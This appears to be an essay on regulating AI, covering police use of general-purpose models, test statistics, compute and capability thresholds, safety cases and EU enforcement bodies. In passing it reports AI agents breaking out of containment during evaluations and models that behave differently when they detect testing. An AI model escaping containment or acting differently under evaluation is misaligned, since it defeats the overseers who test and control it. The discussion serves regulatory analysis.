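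They start from the difference between older police software and a general-purpose model. A face recognition system has one task, so evaluators can measure how often it is wrong and whether it makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups. When a general-purpose model summarizes a witness statement, there is no single correct version to compare the summary with, and the summary can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence is true. If an officer asks the model to explain its result, it can give a plausible answer that has little to do with how it reached that result.

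Older systems also took a long time to build, so there were few of them to review. Now an officer can create a new use by writing a prompt. Some of these uses look harmless until someone relies on them. For example, an officer may have AI summarize an incident to save a little typing, but a supervisor may later read only the summary when deciding whether a child is in danger.

The usual safeguard is for a human to check the output. Relins and Birks think this defeats the software's purpose, because an officer can notice a missing fact only by reading the original material, which the software was meant to spare them. They recommend that police prefer narrow tools where these are sufficient, and pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have tested them on specific police tasks.

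A national body would develop those tests and decide when the evidence was good enough. It would need the power to forbid a use, set conditions and suspend its approval when a model changed. It would also need to be independent of vendors, the police and any government that had promised savings from AI. National testing institutes have the experts but lack these powers.

The case for pooling expertise is strong, but the paper is too pessimistic about measurement. A police force could ask experienced officers to compare a random sample of 300 AI summaries with the original reports and count how often a summary left out a sign that a child was at risk. If they found no such omissions, the force could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. This result would cover only one model and one task, and it would depend on the officers' judgement. But the force would have an actual error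 rate, which it could compare with the rate for summaries written by humans, measured in the same way. If the humans missed more signs, pausing the use of AI summaries would leave some children less safe.

Relins and Birks also give a good argument for keeping local bodies, which is that harm depends on context and findings from one setting carry over poorly to another. A national laboratory may not know that many emergency calls in one town are in Polish, or that people on one estate have stopped reporting crimes because an earlier police tool sent officers to the wrong homes. Members of a local panel may know both. They can also question the chief officer in public, and residents can more easily find out who made a bad decision.

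A single national body also creates a new danger, because every police force would repeat its mistakes. Relins and Birks partly recognise this, worrying that nobody else would have the skill to check the body's work. They want it to publish its methods and reasoning in detail, which would help universities and journalists but would not give a town any say over what its own police use.

The two kinds of body could divide the work. The national body would test models and could ban a use everywhere. A local panel would decide whether its force should adopt a permitted tool, and could set stricter conditions but not looser ones. Local panels would also need to report failures to the national body, because an omission that looks like one officer's carelessness may prove to be a fault in the model when several forces report the same thing.

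## Turning technical findings into decisions

A police force that knows how often its AI summaries leave something out still has to decide whether that is too often. Engineers usually report a rate or a capability, such as one failure per thousand uses, or working attacks on 20 of 41 flaws. A regulator needs yes-or-no decisions that a company can follow and a judge can uphold, such as whether the law covers a system and whether the company met its duty.

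The mismatch caused trouble within weeks of the EU gaining its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Anthropic had reported break-ins by its own models. An engineer would treat these as containment failures and ask how the agents got out, but a lawyer has to ask first whether the AI Act applies. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Act's rules on general-purpose models cover only models put on the market, and a model in testing may not count. The EU opened an investigation anyway, which raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

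### Risk as a measurement and as a legal status

Engineers and the EU AI Act both define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. But the Act mostly sorts systems by use instead of calculating the risk of each one. Software that ranks job applicants is "high-risk" because hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, however rarely the software makes a mistake. This legal status brings duties such as testing and record-keeping. An engineer can therefore be right that a system's measured risk is low while an official is right to classify it as high-risk.

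Rights are harder to fit into this definition. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022), a study of the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, points out that fundamental rights are boundaries, which a government may cross only in narrow circumstances. A system that passes a fairness test with a 2% error rate may still discriminate against 2% of applicants, which no law lets an employer do. Courts normally decide such matters afterwards, one case at a time, while a developer needs a general answer before launch.

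Some industries have found measurements that both technical experts and decision-makers can use. Fry gives the example of European meat safety, where inspectors look for bacteria such as salmonella. A microbiologist can measure them and an official can act on the result. Even there, countries under the same EU rules assess risks quite differently.

### Why "AI" makes a poor legal definition

A law also has to define what it covers. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) draws on European and US law to derive six requirements for legal definitions. A definition should not cover things that need no regulation, or miss things that do. It should be precise, understandable, easy to apply with the information people usually have, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

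Schuett compared definitions of AI by computer scientists, lawyers and governments against these requirements, and found that they did well only on flexibility and failed the most important requirements. Many would cover a harmless program that plays games. A definition based on achieving goals could leave out a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, even though that car most needs regulating. Other definitions refer to human intelligence, which itself has no generally accepted definition.

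Schuett proposes that lawmakers start from the risk they want to reduce and regulate its causes, which could be a technical method, an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as acting physically on the world. This works well for facial recognition, but a general-purpose model has thousands of applications, so lawmakers have to rely mainly on its capabilities, and someone has to test those. The AI Act defines AI broadly but uses a second set of criteria, based on use or capability, for most of its duties, so the broad definition does less harm.

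### No failures in 300 tests

Suppose a company has built an assistant that answers questions about medicines. Evaluators pick 300 users' questions at random, and doctors check the answers. None of the answers would endanger a patient.

If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of 300 safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 74% at a rate of 0.1%, but only about 5% at a rate of 1%. After 300 safe answers, the evaluators can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Statisticians estimate this limit with the rule of three, which divides three by the number of tests when none of them fail. By the same rule, Tutt's standard for self-driving cars would require 265 million miles without a failure.

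If people ask the assistant a million questions a day, the clean result still allows for up to about 10,000 dangerous answers a day, or one per cent. The true number could be zero. The evaluators would need 30,000 tests without a failure to lower the upper limit to 100 a day, and three million to lower it to one a day.

These statistics depend on choices people made. The 95% confidence level is a convention, and at 99% the limit rises to about 1.5%, or 15,000 answers a day. Somebody also decided what "dangerous" means. A fatal dose obviously counts, but an answer that leads someone to see a doctor a day late may or may not. The company also chose to pay for 300 tests rather than 30,000. Orwat and colleagues count sample size among the value judgements in risk regulation because it affects how much risk stays hidden.

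Whether the public should put up with 10,000 dangerous answers a day is a question of acceptability, and more data can inform it but not settle it. If people would otherwise use a search engine that misled them more often, the assistant might save lives overall. The people it harmed could still object that nobody had asked them. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that this moral judgement should not belong to the safety engineers or their managers alone, and should reflect what society as a whole finds acceptable. A reasonable division of the work would look like this:

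| Question | Kind of question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a dangerous answer? | Value judgement, informed by medicine | Regulator, after consulting doctors and patients |
| How many of the 300 answers were dangerous? | Measurement | Evaluators |
| How high could the true rate be? | Statistics, once someone sets the confidence level | Evaluators |
| Do the tests resemble real use? | Technical judgement | Evaluators independent of the company |
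| How many dangerous answers are tolerable? | Value judgement | Legislature, or a regulator it has authorised |
| Does this assistant meet the limit? | Application of a rule to evidence | Regulator, with appeal to a court |

In most of the company procedures described earlier, the developer answers all six.

### When tests differ from use

The calculation assumes that the 300 questions are independent and resemble what users will ask. If the evaluators had written ten questions and reworded each one 30 times, they might have learned little more than they would from ten tests. Ten tests without a failure leave an upper limit of about 26%.

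Real users misspell drug names, write in Polish or forget to mention that they are pregnant. Some ask the important question after 40 messages about something else. The company may also update the model a month later, so the old test result describes a version that nobody uses. Some models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

Attackers are a bigger problem because they look for failures. If each attempt to get round a safeguard has an independent 1% chance of working, someone who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. They can then publish the method, and the safeguard may fail nearly every time someone copies it. For deliberate misuse, a regulator would learn more from how much time and skill a successful attack takes than from the failure rate per attempt.

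### Value choices inside technical work

Engineers can make a decision about justice just by picking a metric. Suppose a company gets 100 job applications from each of two districts, and 50 applicants from the first and 30 from the second are qualified. Software that makes no mistakes selects 50 and 30, so the two districts have equal error rates but different selection rates. To select 40 from each, the software would have to reject ten qualified people from the first district and accept ten unqualified people from the second. No test can show which result is fair, particularly if the second district has worse schools.

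The same goes for the balance between types of error. Orwat and colleagues note that doctors usually worry more about missing a sick patient than about a false alarm, while criminal courts worry more about convicting an innocent person. They argue that numbers can make such choices look like neutral science. They want legislatures to make these choices after public debate, and object to leaving them to developers because developers would weigh other people's rights against their own profits.

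Their diagnosis is convincing, but their remedy has limits. A parliament can't vote on every metric and, as they concede, court rulings may take years and depend on someone suing. Refusing to quantify violations of a right doesn't prevent them, since human officials also make mistakes. A legislature could set the principle and have a regulator choose the metric publicly and give its reasons.

The final Act partly achieves this. From December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk systems will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start, and send the results to a regulator. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for these assessments until January 15, 2027. The assessments should make value choices easier to see, although each will still be written by the organisation that wants to use the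 system.

### Thresholds of computing power

The simplest way to tie a legal duty to a technical fact is to set a numerical threshold. The EU sets one for systemic risk at 10²⁵ training operations, and California's SB 53 sets one for frontier models at 10²⁶.

A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the word-like pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold, though the model may be only slightly more capable. That larger total is about an eighth of California's threshold.

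Judged by Schuett's requirements, a threshold for training computation is precise and easy to apply, and a developer can work out the figure before training starts. Its coverage is poor, because a small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements. It also becomes outdated quickly as developers learn to get more from less computation. Novelli and colleagues thought in 2024 that this was already happening to the EU's figure. The European Commission can change that figure without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

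A regulator that uses a computation threshold accepts less accuracy so that it can apply the rule early. A developer whose model is just over the threshold has to argue its way out of the category, even if the model is harmless. Officials also can't easily see how much computation a company used. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, which Uuk summarises, asked for the capacity to verify companies' claims about this.

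### Thresholds of capability

A capability threshold is closer to the danger, but someone has to judge whether a model has reached it. Anthropic wrote two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and itself judged whether its models had reached them. The lower one covers weapons that already exist in some form, and the higher one covers novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one.

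In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November decision but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. If he is right, Anthropic could judge each model correctly and still miss the one that makes such a jump, which is the model that matters most.

Better experiments exist, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The trial is more informative than a written quiz because participants did the laboratory work themselves, but its models dated from mid-2025, and Anthropic was judging a much stronger one in November 2026. Making a novel weapon would probably also require trained scientists,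 whom the trial did not study. And a non-significant result does not rule out a real difference.

With evidence like this, a careful person could place a model on either side of the threshold, which leaves a lot of room for commercial interest to influence the decision. Publishing the threshold in advance takes away some of a developer's freedom to change its mind after seeing the results. A regulator that relies on the threshold instead of a figure it can easily check will have to deal with disputes about tests. An outside body with access to the same evidence could at least review the close cases.

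### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain required them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. The operator has to explain why its installation is safe, and the regulator looks for weaknesses in the explanation.

For the medicines assistant, the main claim might be that it gives no more than 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The company could support this by claiming that the model gives a dangerous answer less than 1% of the time and that a separate filter catches 90% of those. The model would then produce at most 10,000 dangerous answers a day, and the filter would miss at most 1,000 of them. But the filter may have trouble with the same unusual questions that confuse the model. If it catches only half of the dangerous answers in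 real use, up to 5,000 a day would get through. Critics can challenge a specific claim in an argument set out this way, which they couldn't do with a list of test scores.

The company may start with the conclusion and collect evidence for it. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A company that expects to launch next month could easily make the same mistake.

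Regulators who accept safety cases give up uniform rules and need staff who can critically examine an argument. Developers can choose their own methods, but they have to show their reasoning and state their assumptions, and a court may later read both.

### Technical standards

In older industries an engineer can often look up the acceptable level of risk in a technical standard. The EU wants to do something similar for AI through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows one, authorities assume it has met the matching legal duty unless someone shows otherwise, which is called a presumption of conformity.

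The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the technical standards are very late. The Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which helped persuade lawmakers to postpone the duties that the standards were meant to support. The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026, almost three and a half years after the request. The Commission had still not requested standards for general-purpose models.

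That first standard covers quality management, so it concerns how a company organises its work. Orwat and colleagues warned that standards about process could encourage companies to tick boxes while leaving them to decide how much risk is acceptable. But if a standard did set the level of risk, a private body would be making that decision, and large companies can afford to send more experts to its meetings than campaign groups can. The public gives up some democratic control in exchange for technical detail, and companies give up some freedom of design for legal certainty. Lawmakers could preserve more democratic control by setting the acceptable level of risk themselves and leaving the methods of measurement to the standards bodies.

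### The EU code of practice

For general-purpose models, the EU's code of practice fills the gap. IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, says that 13 independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics and civil society groups. The experts chaired the drafting and revised the text after several rounds of comments, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They finished in July 2025, a year after the EU published the Act, much faster than the standards bodies have worked.

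The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed as adequate. Companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, but this does not give them a presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards can provide. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, and xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list.

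A company that refuses to sign the code must show that it complies in some other way, but it may find the code hard to avoid in practice. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), by a lawyer who represents AI providers, concludes that the office expects providers to have signed the code or complied with its three chapters by other means.

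Developers that sign the EU GPAI Code of Practice give up some secrecy and accept commitments that independent experts wrote. The AI Office accepts that companies will set many of the risk criteria themselves. The text also needs a lot of legal interpretation. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of a single commitment, on who is responsible for risk inside a company, with a detailed checklist.

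### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act gives scientists a formal way to raise an alarm, through a panel of independent experts. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, with no more than three from any one country. Most work at universities. They include Charlotte Stix, whose 2021 paper set out options for a body like the AI Office, and Miles Brundage, who runs the auditing organisation AVERI.

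The panel's main power is the qualified alert. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets it send one to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must give facts and reasons. At least a simple majority of members must agree, according to *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, a copy of the rules from the consultancy Springflod. With 60 members, that means at least 31 votes.

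A majority vote gives an alert more authority, because nobody can dismiss it as the view of a few worried researchers. But 31 people with other jobs have to agree on what may be an urgent and highly technical matter. Even then, the law allows the Commission to investigate but doesn't require it to. The scientists no longer control what happens to their finding, but the Commission would find it awkward to ignore a reasoned warning from a majority of its own experts. Requiring the Commission to reply in writing within a few weeks would strengthen the alert without making it binding.

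The panel has already had some influence. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped control. The office asked the companies to report every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. Contributing questions is a good use of scientists, because a lawyer might not know which ones would be hardest to evade.

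### Mixed teams and technical staff

A panel that meets occasionally can't replace people who do the work every day, like the lawyers and computer scientists in Novelli and colleagues' proposed competence centre. In the medicines example, the lawyer would ask what the company counted as a failure before the tests began, while the definition could still change. The engineer could warn that no one could verify a draft rule requiring "no dangerous answers", so each would give up some control over their own part of the work.

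Another way to mix skills is secondment, in which an expert works for a regulator for a year or two and then returns to a permanent employer. US law allows universities to lend staff to federal agencies for up to four years. An engineer on loan from an AI developer would know more about current models than most academics, but would soon go back to a company the agency oversees. The engineer could help design tests for the whole industry, but should not work on cases involving that employer or its competitors.

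Regulators are short of technical staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The experts behind the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 in the office's safety unit. The Act requires national authorities to have enough technical staff permanently available, but Novelli and colleagues found no equivalent rule for the AI Office. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The November open letter complained that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

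There is little evidence on whether mixed bodies, such as the review boards that Hadley and colleagues studied, make better decisions about AI. Medicine offers a partial comparison. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross found in 2019 that the FDA went against its expert committees' advice in about 22% of cases between 2008 and 2015, usually to be stricter. Non-binding advice can evidently influence decisions, although the study measured agreement, not whether the decisions were right.

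Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by giving the same file on an AI system to several panels, some made up only of engineers, some only of lawyers, and some mixed. They could plant errors in the file, such as ten tests reworded and counted as 300, or a safety claim that doesn't match the legal duty, and count how many errors each panel found.
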